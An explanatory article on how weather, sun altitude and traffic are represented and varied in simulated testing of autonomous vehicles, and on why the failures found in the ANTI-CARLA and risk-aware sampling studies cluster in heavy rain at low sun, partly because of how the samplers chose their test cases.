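# Weather, time of day and traffic density in the testing of autonomous vehicles, and why failures cluster in heavy rain and at dusk

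## The operating conditions of a driving system and the space of its tests

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Engineers test these vehicles by varying conditions such as cloud, rain, the height of the sun and the number of other cars, and noting the conditions in which the vehicle fails. Much of this work takes place in driving simulators. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested a camera-based driving system in a simulator and found that it failed "mostly in high precipitation and dusk". The system may fail more often when it rains and the sun is low, or the search for failures may simply have run more tests in those conditions.

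If a driving system performs worse in rain at dusk, it may need another kind of sensor or more training images from rainy evenings. But failures can also cluster there only because the search ran more tests in those conditions, and then the cluster isn't evidence that the system performs worse in them.

### Where a system may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which its makers designed it to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, explicitly includes limits on the time of day and requirements for certain traffic to be present or absent.

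In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer DRIVE PILOT, a system that drives while the person behind the wheel stays ready to take over (California DMV, 2023). The system may operate only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, and the permit excludes heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Under the permits listed in California DMV (2026), WeRide may test without a safety driver only in the daytime and in weather no worse than light rain, whereas Nuro may run at any hour, in light rain and light to moderate fog.

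So a failure in heavy rain at dusk could be a serious defect in one system and fall outside the ODD of another. DRIVE PILOT should not be driving in heavy rain at all, so a test there would mostly check whether the system detects that it has left its ODD. A research system like the one in *ANTI-CARLA* has no permit, so the limits that the testers choose stand in for an ODD. The permits also describe conditions in words such as "light rain" and "daytime", which are clear enough to a driver, but someone has to choose a number for each before a simulator can use them.

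International rules also call for manufacturers to state these limits. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft of a global technical regulation, manufacturers would have to describe the ODD, including weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley. On 30 July 2026, United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft UN Regulation on approving such vehicles. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

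### From sensors to steering

A driving system continuously turns sensor readings into motion in three steps. In the first, perception, software uses data from cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and satellite positioning to locate the lane, other vehicles, pedestrians and signals. In the second, planning, it chooses a path and a speed. In the third, control, it converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), outlines the same steps in ISO 34501, its vocabulary for test scenarios. In some systems, the steps are less separate. The system in *ANTI-CARLA* learned to drive from camera images by imitating a second program that had full knowledge of the simulated world, so much of its perception and planning happens inside one neural network.

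The steps form a loop. Ramakrishna and colleagues write the simulation as a function that takes the vehicle's current state, the environment and the controller, and returns the next state:

$$\text{state}_{t+1} = \text{Sim}(\text{state}_t, E_t, C)$$

Here $E_t$ describes the weather, time of day, traffic and road, and $C$ is the driving system. A small error at one moment moves the car, and from its new position the camera takes a different picture, which may be harder or easier to read. A system can therefore recover from many perception errors and still crash because of a few, so a tester who cares about crashes has to run the whole loop, not only score the perception software on still images. Rain and low light mostly affect perception, though on a real road rain also reduces tyre grip, which affects control. Dense traffic mostly makes planning harder.

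Responsibility for a failure in this chain depends on the kind of system. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within its ODD, as robotaxis do. A driver assistance system steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for supervising it. The industry's scale of automation puts assistance at Levels 1 and 2 and ADS at Levels 3 to 5. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers assistance systems that both steer and control speed, only an ADS may permit the driver to disengage from driving. An assistance system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, and the regulation relies on the driver to deal with them. Brand names do not reliably indicate the level. Tesla itself classed the product it sold as "Full Self-Driving" at Level 2, as The Star's *Mercedes-Benz beats Tesla for California's approval of automated driving tech* (2023) reported.

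The difference between driver assistance and an ADS affects what counts as a failure in testing. If an assistance system loses the lane in a downpour, an alert driver can correct it and prevent a crash, whereas a simulator with no driver records a crash. The *ANTI-CARLA* tests had no human driver, so they evaluated the software as if it were an ADS.

### Scenes, scenarios and triggering conditions

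ISO 34501 defines a scene as a snapshot of the vehicle, the road, everyone else on it and the relations between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. In ISO's example of a scenario, a pedestrian steps into the street as the vehicle approaches at a set speed, and the vehicle should slow down, stop and wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

A test case is one run of the vehicle under one combination of values, for example a run through a crossing with rain at 60 on the simulator's scale and the sun 5 degrees above the horizon. Terminology varies between papers. Ramakrishna and colleagues use "scene" for 30 to 60 seconds of driving, which would be a scenario in the ISO vocabulary. They count a test case as a failure if the vehicle commits an infraction (a collision or a rule violation that the simulator records, such as running a red light) or does not complete its route.

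Weather can make an autonomous vehicle fail without breaking anything in it. The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers this kind of problem, in which every part works as specified but the vehicle still does something dangerous because the specification left something out or the technology has limits. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is the specific condition in a scenario that activates the weakness and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a short circuit, a software bug or a dead sensor.

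The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign and the moment led to the mistake. A wet dusk would fit the same pattern. The weakness might be a network's inability to find the edges of a dark car in a rain-streaked image, which is present at noon too but has no consequences until the light fades. The definition also allows several conditions to build up gradually, which matters here because rain or low sun alone may not be enough to cause a failure.

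The ISO standard suggests calling a condition a "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that it can set off the reaction. This distinction applies to the *ANTI-CARLA* result. A cluster of failures in wet dusk is enough to make wet dusk a potential triggering condition. Establishing that it is a triggering condition requires a comparison with other conditions, ideally by rerunning the same route with only the rain or the light changed.

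### The test space

Each condition that a tester varies is a test variable, and the interval over which it varies is its test range. The test space is every combination of values that the ranges allow, or in mathematical terms the product of the ranges. For their reported experiments Ramakrishna and colleagues varied cloud and precipitation from 0 to 100, the time of day from 0 to 90 (as an angle, with dusk at 0) and traffic from 0 to 50, so that

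$$T = [0,100] \times [0,100] \times [0,90] \times [0,50].$$

A test case is one point in $T$, and a condition such as "wet dusk" is a region of $T$ whose boundaries depend on who defines it. If wet dusk means precipitation above 60 and a sun angle below 10, it covers 40% of the precipitation range and about 11% of the sun-angle range, or about 4% of the test space. A broader definition that takes the upper half of the precipitation range and the lower half of the sun-angle range covers 25%. If a sampler (the algorithm that picks the next test case) draws points uniformly at random, these percentages are also the expected shares of its tests in each region.

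Testing every combination is impractical, even with only four variables. Eleven evenly spaced values for each give 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. *ANTI-CARLA* gives a time of roughly five minutes per test case, so one computer would need about 51 days to run them all. With twenty-one values for each variable, it would need almost two years. Both estimates cover only one route and one version of the software. Zhu (2025) argues in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* that organising tests around difficult environmental conditions is more efficient and feasible than testing every scenario.

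Aiming tests at difficult conditions is a sensible way to find failures. But when testers do this, or use an adaptive sampler that returns to conditions where the system failed before, the pattern of failures they find depends partly on which conditions they tested.

### Failure rate, share of failures and failures on the road

The sentence "most failures happen in wet dusk" can refer to three different quantities. For a condition $c$, $N_c$ is the number of test cases and $F_c$ is the number of those that fail.

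The failure rate in the condition is the fraction of its own test cases that fail:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid c) = \frac{F_c}{N_c}$$

The share of failures is the fraction of all the failures found that lie in $c$. It depends on the failure rate and also on $q(c)$, the fraction of tests that took place in $c$:

$$S_{\text{test}}(c) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid c)\, q(c)}{\sum_k P(\text{fail} \mid k)\, q(k)}$$

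The sum in the denominator runs over all conditions and is simply the overall failure rate of the tests.

The contribution to failures on the road has the same form, with exposure in place of testing. Exposure is how much driving takes place in a condition; $e(c)$ is that amount as a fraction of all driving:

$$S_{\text{road}}(c) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid c)\, e(c)}{\sum_k P(\text{fail} \mid k)\, e(k)}$$

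Suppose a hypothetical system fails in 40% of test cases in wet conditions at dusk and in 10% of test cases in all other conditions. Two testers each run 400 test cases on it. An operator then uses it for 10,000 stretches of ordinary driving, each as long as a test case.

| | Fraction of runs in wet dusk | Failures in wet dusk | Failures elsewhere | Wet dusk's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
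| First tester, 400 runs | 25% | 40 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 57% |
| Second tester, 400 runs | 60% | 96 of 240 | 16 of 160 | 86% |
| Road, 10,000 runs | 1% | 40 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | about 4% |

The system is the same in all three rows. The first tester could truthfully report that most failures occurred in wet dusk, the second that nearly all did, and the operator that hardly any did.

Uneven sampling can make failures cluster even when the failure rate is the same everywhere. If a system fails in 10% of test cases in every condition, and a sampler runs 60% of its 400 tests in wet dusk, it finds 24 failures there and 16 elsewhere. Wet dusk then accounts for 60% of the failures, although the system is no more likely to fail there. An adaptive sampler can produce such a cluster by chance. If an early failure happens to fall in wet dusk, the sampler runs more tests under similar conditions, and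 failures accumulate there even at the ordinary rate.

The ratio of the failure rates inside and outside a condition can be calculated from the share of failures only if the tester publishes how many tests fell on each side. The ratio is the odds of the failures (those inside the condition over those outside) divided by the odds of the tests. In the first row of the table, that is 40/30 divided by 100/300, which gives 4. The second row gives 96/16 divided by 240/160, which is also 4, and the third row gives the same result. This is the true ratio of the two failure rates, 40% to 10%, and it does not depend on how the tests were divided. Ramakrishna and colleagues plot their passed and failed test cases but do not give these test counts for wet dusk.

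The total number of failures is a weaker clue. In the example, it rises from 70 to 112 when the second tester moves more tests into wet dusk. If the failure rates were equal, the total would have stayed the same, apart from chance. So if a sampler finds clearly more failures than random testing does, some parts of the test space are probably worse than others, but the total alone is not enough to determine which parts are worse or which variable is responsible.

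Even when failures are counted correctly, an adaptive sampler can give a misleading failure rate for a region because it tests some parts more than others. Suppose the system always fails in the worst quarter of the wet-dusk region and fails 20% of the time in the rest. The average over the whole region is 40%, but a sampler that puts half of its wet-dusk tests in the worst quarter will measure 60%. Spreading tests evenly over the region avoids this, as does weighting each result by the share of the region it represents.

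Applying the test results to the road also requires assuming that the failure rate is the same on the street as in the simulator. That assumption has to be tested and is often doubtful. If it holds for the invented system, lowering the failure rate at wet dusk to the ordinary 10% would prevent 30 of its 1,030 failures on the road, while lowering the rate everywhere else from 10% to 9% would prevent 99. An operator who wants fewer failures in total should start with the second improvement, at least if failures are about equally severe. A passenger who takes the car home every wet evening faces four times the ordinary failure rate, and would reasonably want the wet-dusk improvement first.

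## How cloud, rain, light and traffic are turned into numbers

Standards bodies describe weather in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour, while driving simulators have settings that control how the image looks. Both use words like precipitation and cloud, but few of the values convert between the two.

The international standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023). Its British forerunner, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), set out numerical classes for rain, light and cloud. The rain and cloud classes were optional, so two manufacturers could follow PAS 1883 and still mean different things by "heavy rain". BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025 and reused its number for a guide to applying the ISO standard, *Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025).

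The CARLA simulator has fourteen weather settings, each with a default value. The details below of how they change the picture come mostly from *Weather.cpp*, a file in CARLA's 2026 development code. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran *ANTI-CARLA* on an older version, in which the same values may have produced different pictures.

### Rain

Under PAS 1883, a rainfall limit has to be in millimetres per hour. One millimetre of rain is a litre of water on every square metre of ground. Khastgir suggests five classes:

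| Class | Rainfall |
|---|---|
| Light rain | below 2.5 mm/h |
| Moderate rain | 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Heavy rain | 7.6 to 50 mm/h |
| Violent rain | 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Cloudburst | above 100 mm/h |

The heaviest rain in the heavy class is more than six times as intense as the lightest, so two testers can both report results for heavy rain after testing quite different weather. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of the international standard, uses the same upper limit for light rain in an example of a system that cannot handle anything heavier.

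A rainfall rate also depends on the period over which it is averaged. Suppose rain falls at 60 mm/h for one minute and the rest of the hour is dry. A gauge that averages over that minute records violent rain, while one that averages over the hour records 1 mm/h, which is light. Khastgir therefore requires the averaging interval and the size of the area to be stated with the rate, and warns that rainfall at the vehicle may be far above the average. A limit can also include a duration. In one example from the ISO draft, a system may operate in heavy rain for up to two minutes.

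CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100 and has no unit, so a value of 60 does not mean 60 mm/h or 60% of any particular downpour. Raising it adds falling drops to each simulated camera's image. In CARLA's 2026 code it also darkens an overcast sky, and at 100 the cloud layer gives off a quarter of its usual light. The developers were matching the appearance of rain rather than an amount of water, and their comments compare the result with footage of real rain, in which the sky is mid-grey.

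Puddles and wet tarmac have their own settings. "Precipitation deposits" controls how much of the road lies under puddles, and "wetness" controls how wet the surface looks. Both default to 0 and stay there when a tester raises precipitation, so heavy rain can fall on a road that looks dry. This may have happened in *ANTI-CARLA*, by Ramakrishna and colleagues. The paper prints part of a specification file that has entries for cloud and precipitation but none for puddles or wetness, and the framework gives unselected parameters their default values. If nothing else in the framework changed those two settings, its heavy-rain tests lacked the reflections of headlights and traffic signals that appear on a wet road in the evening.

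### Cloud and fog

Meteorologists measure cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky. On Khastgir's scale, 0 to 1 okta is clear, 1 to 2 is few clouds (so exactly 1 okta fits both classes), 3 to 4 is scattered, 5 to 7 is broken and 8 is overcast. Cloud cover affects whether direct sunlight reaches the road and casts shadows. It does not measure how thick the cloud is, so a thin white layer and a black storm cloud can both be 8 oktas.

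CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h* limits cloudiness to values from 0 to 100, again without a unit. The rendered sky does not change evenly over that range, so an okta cannot be counted as 12.5 points, and a setting of 50 need not cover half the sky. In CARLA's 2026 code, raising cloudiness dims the direct sun throughout the range, but the clouds begin to close into a continuous layer only at 80, and the light from that layer is at full strength by 84. A tester who samples cloudiness in steps of 10 would miss most of that change.

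For fog, the physical measure is the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the range is $R$, the fraction of light left after a distance $d$ in even fog is

$$0.05^{\,d/R}.$$

In fog with an optical range of 200 metres, about 22% of the light is left after 100 metres. CARLA has separate settings for fog density, the distance at which the fog starts and how quickly it thins with height. A higher density hides distant objects in the picture, but the density value is not an optical range.

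### Light and the definition of dusk

Engineers can describe light by the sun's height or by how much light reaches the ground, measured in lux (lx). Khastgir counts ambient light above 2,000 lx as day and below 1 lx as night, with "low-ambient lighting" in between. The following table gives rough values for open ground under a clear sky.

| Sun altitude | Moment in the evening | Typical light | Class in PAS 1883 |
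|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | None (sun directly overhead) | 100,000 lx | Day |
| 0° | Sunset, dusk begins | 400 lx | Low-ambient |
| −6° | Civil twilight ends, dusk ends | 3 lx | Low-ambient |
| −12° | Nautical twilight ends | 0.01 lx | Night |

Dusk is the period in which the sun sinks from 0 to −6 degrees, which astronomers call evening civil twilight. The sun's upper edge disappears when its centre is at about −0.8 degrees, because the air bends its light. The light falls roughly a hundredfold during dusk. Heavy cloud can make it much darker, so on a wet winter afternoon the light may drop into the low-ambient class while the sun is well above the horizon. A test report that gives only the sun's altitude doesn't record this effect of cloud.

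In the *ANTI-CARLA* experiments, the sun's angle, which sets the time of day, ranged from 0 to 90 degrees, although the specification file that Ramakrishna and colleagues print allows −90 to 90. The sun therefore never went below the horizon, and the tests excluded both night and the darker part of dusk, from 0 to −6 degrees. The "dusk" in which the system failed was the last of the daylight, when a low sun can shine straight into a camera, so the result is evidence about the effect of a low sun rather than of darkness.

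Sun altitude is the one setting considered here that has the same unit in the simulator and outside it. Even so, the right angle does not guarantee the right amount of light. According to comments in CARLA's 2026 code, the simulated sun previously dropped from 100,000 lx at +1 degree to 5 lx at −0.5 degrees, so dusk was almost an instant cut to night. The developers replaced the cut with a gradual fade. For a sun altitude $h$ between 1 and −7 degrees, the fraction of the sunlight that remains is

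$$f(h) = 10^{-4(1-h)/11},$$

and below that it eases down to zero at −10 degrees. This leaves 43% at sunset and about 0.3% at −6 degrees. The street lamps come on at 0.8 degrees. It isn't clear whether the version behind *ANTI-CARLA* had the same sudden cut. If it did, two test cases half a degree apart could have differed as much as day and night.

Sudden changes in the time of day between test cases can also cause lighting errors. After a jump from day to night in one of CARLA's towns, the developers found that buildings stayed lit as if by day for 24 seconds, because the program updates reflected light gradually. They have since cut the delay to about 6 seconds. In a test case as short as those in *ANTI-CARLA*, a 24-second delay would put much of a night drive in the wrong light.

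Clock time is a poor substitute for sun altitude. The altitude $h$ depends on the latitude $\varphi$, on the sun's declination $\delta$ (which changes with the date) and on the hour angle $H$, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour after solar noon:

$$\sin h = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos H$$

At six in the evening in London, the sun is about 28 degrees above the horizon in late June and about 18 degrees below it in late December, so "tested at 6 pm" could mean full daylight or full night. A permit that allows driving "in the daytime" is similarly ambiguous until someone decides whether the day ends at sunset, at the end of civil twilight or when the light falls to 2,000 lx.

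### Traffic

Khastgir lists the density of road users, the volume of traffic and the flow rate as parts of an ODD, but gives no numerical classes for any of them. Density is the number of vehicles on a stretch of road at one moment, and flow is the number that pass a point in a given time. For steady traffic, they are linked by

$$\text{flow} = \text{density} \times \text{average speed}.$$

A lane with 12 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h has a flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour, and so does a lane with 80 vehicles per kilometre at 15 km/h. The first is a fairly open motorway and the second is a queue, and they present a driving system with different problems. An ODD that limits only flow would include both or exclude both.

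CARLA's weather settings do not include traffic, so testers choose its range separately. The specification file in *ANTI-CARLA* has traffic density from 0 to 10, while the reported experiments used 0 to 50. A related paper, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), used 0 to 20. None of these ranges has a unit. If the numbers are counts of vehicles, they must be divided by the length of road to give densities. Twenty vehicles on 2 kilometres of lane make 10 per kilometre, but only 1 per kilometre on 20 kilometres. Without that length, readers cannot tell whether the top of the range represents rush-hour traffic.

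### Lidar, radar and tyres

In the CARLA releases available when Ramakrishna and colleagues ran their tests, the weather settings changed only the colour camera's image. Simulated lidar readings, radar readings and tyre grip were the same in a downpour as on a dry day. In the 2026 development code, CARLA's *Weather.h* similarly attaches falling rain to each camera and has no equivalent for lidar, radar or tyres. Testers who want rain to affect the lidar data have to add a physical model of it, and reduced grip is a separate setting.

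This limitation did relatively little harm in *ANTI-CARLA*, because the system under test steered by camera, and the simulated rain does affect camera images. But if a car had both lidar and cameras, its lidar would still work perfectly in a simulated cloudburst, so the car would probably look more reliable in rain than it really is. The simulated rain also can't make a vehicle skid or lengthen its braking distance, so when it causes a failure, it does so by changing what the camera sees.

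In monoDrive, another simulator, the precipitation amount also runs from 0 to 100, but raising it weakens the lidar signal as well as adding rain to the picture. A value of 60 there is therefore a different test from 60 in CARLA, even for the same driving software.

### Unlikely combinations

Some combinations in a test space are very rare on real roads, such as heavy rain under a clear sky, which happens briefly when wind carries drops sideways from a nearby cloud. If a sampler draws cloudiness and precipitation independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, 16% of its test cases combine heavy rain (precipitation above 60) with cloudiness below 40. Only a fifth of the heavy-rain cases have cloudiness above 80. In CARLA's 2026 code, rain darkens the sky only when cloudiness is above 80, so the sky is too bright in the other four fifths.

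Traffic also varies with the time of day and the weather. Rush hour stays at about the same time all year but dusk does not, so in London they coincide for only part of the year. Rain slows drivers down, which raises the density for a given flow.

Unlikely combinations still have some use. A run with heavy rain and a bright sky, which hardly ever occur together on a real road, lets the tester separate the effect of raindrops from that of poor light. These combinations become a problem when the tester adds up failures over the whole test space, because sunny downpours then count as much as ordinary wet weather.

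The limits of an ODD can also depend on one another. In an example from the ISO draft, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, so a test at 60 km/h is inside the ODD when it is dry and outside it when it rains. Khastgir points out that a table with one row for each condition is easy to fill in but may miss such links, whereas a written rule can include an exception such as "no motorways in rainfall".

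### Scenario languages

A scenario language is a notation for specifying what varies between test cases and what stays fixed, so that a program can generate the cases. The basic entry for a variable gives a range and a distribution, such as "precipitation, uniform between 0 and 100", from which samplers then pick values.

Scenic is a popular language of this kind and works with CARLA. In a Scenic program, the tester gives each variable a distribution and can add requirements that link several variables. The program draws values at random and discards any combination that breaks a requirement. For example, a requirement might be that cloudiness is at least 80 whenever precipitation is above 20. If both variables are drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, 36% of the draws pass. Discarding the rest takes almost no computing time, because the simulator never runs them, but it changes the mix of weather.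 The share of test cases with precipitation above 20 falls from 80% to 44%. A tester who wants to keep the original amount of rain can draw precipitation first and then draw cloudiness from a range that depends on it.

The specification file in *ANTI-CARLA* is simpler. Alongside the ranges, it has limits on how much a value may change from one scene to the next: 2 for weather, 2 for traffic and 1 for pedestrians. Written as a formula, the limit on a variable $v$ between scene $i$ and scene $i+1$ is

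$$|v_i - v_{i+1}| \le \alpha_v.$$

In the risk-aware sampling paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues allow 5 points for precipitation and cloud, 10 degrees for the time of day and 10 for traffic. They also make traffic density depend on the type of road. Neither set of constraints links rain to cloud, so both allow heavy rain from a clear sky.

The limits are meant to make a series of scenes look like weather that develops naturally, but they do this only partly. With a limit of 2, precipitation needs at least 50 changes of scene to go from 0 to 100, which is 25 to 50 minutes of driving if each scene lasts 30 to 60 seconds. A real shower can start much faster, and Khastgir notes that rainfall varies over seconds. The simulated sun, by contrast, can move too fast. Its limit allows a 10-degree change in altitude between consecutive scenes, but the real sun's altitude changes by at most 15 degrees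 an hour, so the same change takes at least 40 minutes. The limits also affect which scenes are tested, because one of the samplers in the risk-aware paper uses them to set how far it moves from a dangerous scene when searching for the next one.

Some formats describe weather in physical terms. *Class Weather*, part of ASAM's OpenSCENARIO format for exchanging scenarios between programs, gives cloud cover in oktas, fog as a visual range and temperature in kelvin. This makes a scenario easier to compare with a weather report, but someone still has to decide which CARLA value will stand for each physical one.

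### One wet rush hour on three scales

This example is set in London at 6:15 pm on a rainy 20 October, about twenty minutes after sunset, when the sun is about 3.5 degrees below the horizon. Roadside instruments record the values in the second column below, and the simulated route has 10 kilometres of lanes.

| Condition | Measured value | PAS 1883 | CARLA | Source of the CARLA value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
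| Rain | 10 mm/h over one minute | Heavy rain | Precipitation 60 | A guess from the picture |
| Water on the road | 1 mm film, some puddles | Wet road, standing water | Wetness 80, deposits 50 | A guess from the picture |
| Cloud | 8 oktas | Overcast | Cloudiness 100 | Both scales end here |
| Sun altitude | −3.5° | No class below the horizon | Sun altitude −3.5 | Exact |
| Light | 10 lx | Low-ambient | No setting | Follows from sun, cloud and lamps |
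| Mist | Optical range of 2 km | Mist, with the range in metres | Fog density 5 | A guess from the picture |
| Traffic | 40 vehicles per km of lane, at 20 km/h | Density and flow, without classes | 400 vehicles | 40 per km × 10 km |

Only the sun altitude converts exactly. Traffic can be converted once the length of the lanes is known, and the result is far above 50, the largest value in the *ANTI-CARLA* experiments. If 50 is the number of vehicles on the whole route, it would give 5 vehicles per kilometre here, which is light traffic for a city. Overcast cloud converts well enough because it is at the end of both scales, but a value in the middle, such as 4 oktas, would not. For rain, a second tester could choose 40 or 80 for the same evening, and no document would show which was right.

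There is also no formula for converting CARLA's precipitation setting into millimetres per hour. Suppose a camera system starts to fail in CARLA when precipitation goes above 60, and its manufacturer wants to exclude such rain from the ODD. The manufacturer can't write "60" in a permit application. It would have to run the camera in rain of a known rate, compare the images with simulated ones and find the setting that matches best. Even then, the result would hold only for that camera and that version of the simulator.

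## Searches in simulation that found failures in heavy rain and at dusk

Two 2022 papers from a research group at Vanderbilt University report a cluster of failures in wet conditions at dusk. Ramakrishna and colleagues presented *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling* at an IEEE conference on assured autonomy and *ANTI-CARLA* at one on intelligent transport systems. The second paper isn't an independent check on the first, because they have four authors in common and use the same simulator, the same search algorithm and driving systems built by the same method.

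### The driving system under test

Both studies tested a type of camera controller that learns by imitating a program with a perfect map of its surroundings. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) devised the method in *Learning by cheating*. Their map-based program had first learned from an autopilot. The controller receives only the camera image, its speed and the next turn.

The method scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark, where a run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time, even if it collides with something or runs a red light. *ANTI-CARLA* counts both against the car, so a controller could score 100% on the benchmark and still fail many of the paper's test cases. The paper nevertheless presents the method's failures as surprising in light of its benchmark score.

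Chen and colleagues trained their controller in four kinds of weather: clear noon, clear noon after rain, heavy rain at noon and clear sunset. It therefore learned from heavy rain and from a low sun, but never from both together. The Vanderbilt group followed the same procedure but collected its own training data, so its mix of weather may have differed.

The car in the risk-aware study also had a radar-based emergency brake, which overrode the throttle when the distance to an obstacle fell to the distance the car needed to stop. The controller in *ANTI-CARLA* drove by camera alone.

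### Random, grid and Halton sampling

Random search draws each variable uniformly from its test range. Over thousands of draws it covers the test space evenly, though the first hundred can leave large gaps.

Grid search fixes a list of values for each variable and works through the combinations in order. A short grid search therefore covers only a small part of the test space, and its results depend heavily on where it starts. With 11 values for each of four variables, the first 250 combinations include every value of two variables, three values of the third and only one value of the fourth.

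A Halton sequence spreads its points more evenly than random draws do. Each variable has a different prime base, and its values come from writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in that base, reversing the digits and placing them after the point. Base 2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. If base 2 sets precipitation (0 to 100) and base 3 sets the sun's angle (0 to 90 degrees), the first four test cases are (50, 30), (25, 60), (75, 10) and (12.5, 40). The sequence is the same wherever the search begins.

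These three samplers are passive, meaning they choose each test case without regard to earlier results. Ramakrishna and colleagues built two samplers meant to return to conditions that caused problems in earlier tests.

### Random Neighborhood Search and Guided Bayesian Optimization

Random Neighborhood Search (RNS) alternates between random draws and local searches:

1. Draw every variable at random from its whole range, run the scene and compute a risk score.
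2. If the score is below a threshold, go back to step 1.
3. If it is above the threshold, draw the next scene from a small box around the risky one.
4. Keep drawing from the box until a scene scores below the threshold, or until the original scene has six earlier scenes within a distance of 10. Then go back to step 1.

In the risk-aware study, the limits on change between scenes set the range of conditions for the next scene. If a scene with precipitation 80, cloud 60, the sun at 20 degrees and traffic 10 turns out to be risky, the next scene has precipitation between 75 and 85, cloud between 55 and 65, the sun between 10 and 30 degrees and traffic between 0 and 20. It must also be within 10 metres of the same place on the road.

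Guided Bayesian Optimization (GBO) replaces the random draws with a statistical model, a Gaussian process. From the scenes run so far, the model predicts a risk score $\mu_n(x)$ for any untested scene $x$, along with the uncertainty of that prediction, $\sigma_n(x)$. After an initial batch of random scenes, the sampler repeatedly picks

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in B}\left[\mu_n(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_n(x)\right],$$

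where $B$ is the box that the limits on change allow. It then runs the scene and refits the model. The number $\beta$ controls how much the sampler values uncertainty. Ramakrishna and colleagues set it to 30, so the sampler adds about 5.5 standard deviations to each prediction. A scene with a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.05 is then worth 1.17, and a scene with a lower prediction of 0.5 but an uncertainty of 0.2 is worth 1.60. GBO would run the second scene. With $\beta$ at 1 it would run the first.

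The risk-aware study ran each sampler for 250 scenes, starting from a dry, cloudless scene with no traffic and the sun at 45 degrees. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Search time | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 min | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 min | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 min | 34 |
| RNS | 83% | 332 min | 38 |
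| GBO | 92% | 897 min | 15 |

GBO has the highest share but the lowest yield per hour, because the time needed to refit its model grows with the cube of the number of scenes. It also had an advantage over the other samplers because its model started with the random sampler's results. RNS is the better choice for a tester with a fixed amount of computer time.

### What the risk score measured

A high-risk scene need not contain a failure. The label means that the scene scored above 0.65, the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier set of calibration scenes. If the test scenes had resembled the calibration scenes, about 5% of random draws would have scored above 0.65, but 66% did, so the calibration set must have been much milder than the test space. Infractions stayed low even where the risk score was high, which Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute to the controller's training and the emergency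 brake.

The score is the sum of an infraction score and an estimated collision rate. Running a stop sign adds 0.7 and running a red light adds 0.8, so either one makes a scene high-risk in any weather. The collision rate comes from a method that Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, had developed earlier:

$$\lambda = \left[T_1(1-B_1) + T_2(1-B_2)\right](1-B_3)$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the rates at which pedestrians and vehicles get in the car's way, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the chances that the camera controller handles them, and $B_3$ is the chance that the emergency brake does.

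The probability $B_3$ falls as precipitation rises. Hartsell and colleagues report that the noise in their simulated radar grew with precipitation. CARLA's weather settings don't affect radar readings, so the team presumably added that noise itself. If, for example, the brake fails in 10% of emergencies on a dry day and 30% in a downpour, the estimated collision rate triples in the rain, even if the camera controller drives equally well in both.

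Weather also affects the score through $B_1$ and $B_2$, which depend on a detector that measures how much the current images differ from the training images. Unfamiliar weather can therefore raise the score even when the car has done nothing wrong. A search that maximises such a score will tend to move towards rain, so a cluster of high-risk scenes in rain is weak evidence that the car drives worse there.

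Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated risk and actual collisions over 600 simulated runs. But in the six scenes they used for one comparison, the weather and the component faults got worse together, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of rain.

### The wet-dusk region and the retraining experiment

Ramakrishna and colleagues concluded from their searches that the car was susceptible to "dusk with high precipitation", which they define as a sun angle below 45 degrees and precipitation above 50. Each condition covers half of its test range, so together they cover a quarter of all combinations of sun angle and precipitation.

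A sun at 45 degrees is far too high for dusk. In London, the sun stays below that height all day from early September to early April, so this definition would count all those daylight hours as dusk. The study's starting conditions include "noon" at both 45 and 90 degrees, which suggests that the team treated everything below 45 as evening. A cluster in this region therefore covers failures in rain with the sun anywhere from the horizon to 45 degrees above it.

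The team then retrained the controller on its original data plus 50 high-risk scenes that RNS had found. It ran the old and new versions through 80 scenes, some random and some in which the system had failed before. The original committed infractions in 11 scenes and the retrained version in 6. According to the paper, most of the improvement came in the wet, low-sun region, though both versions kept running red lights.

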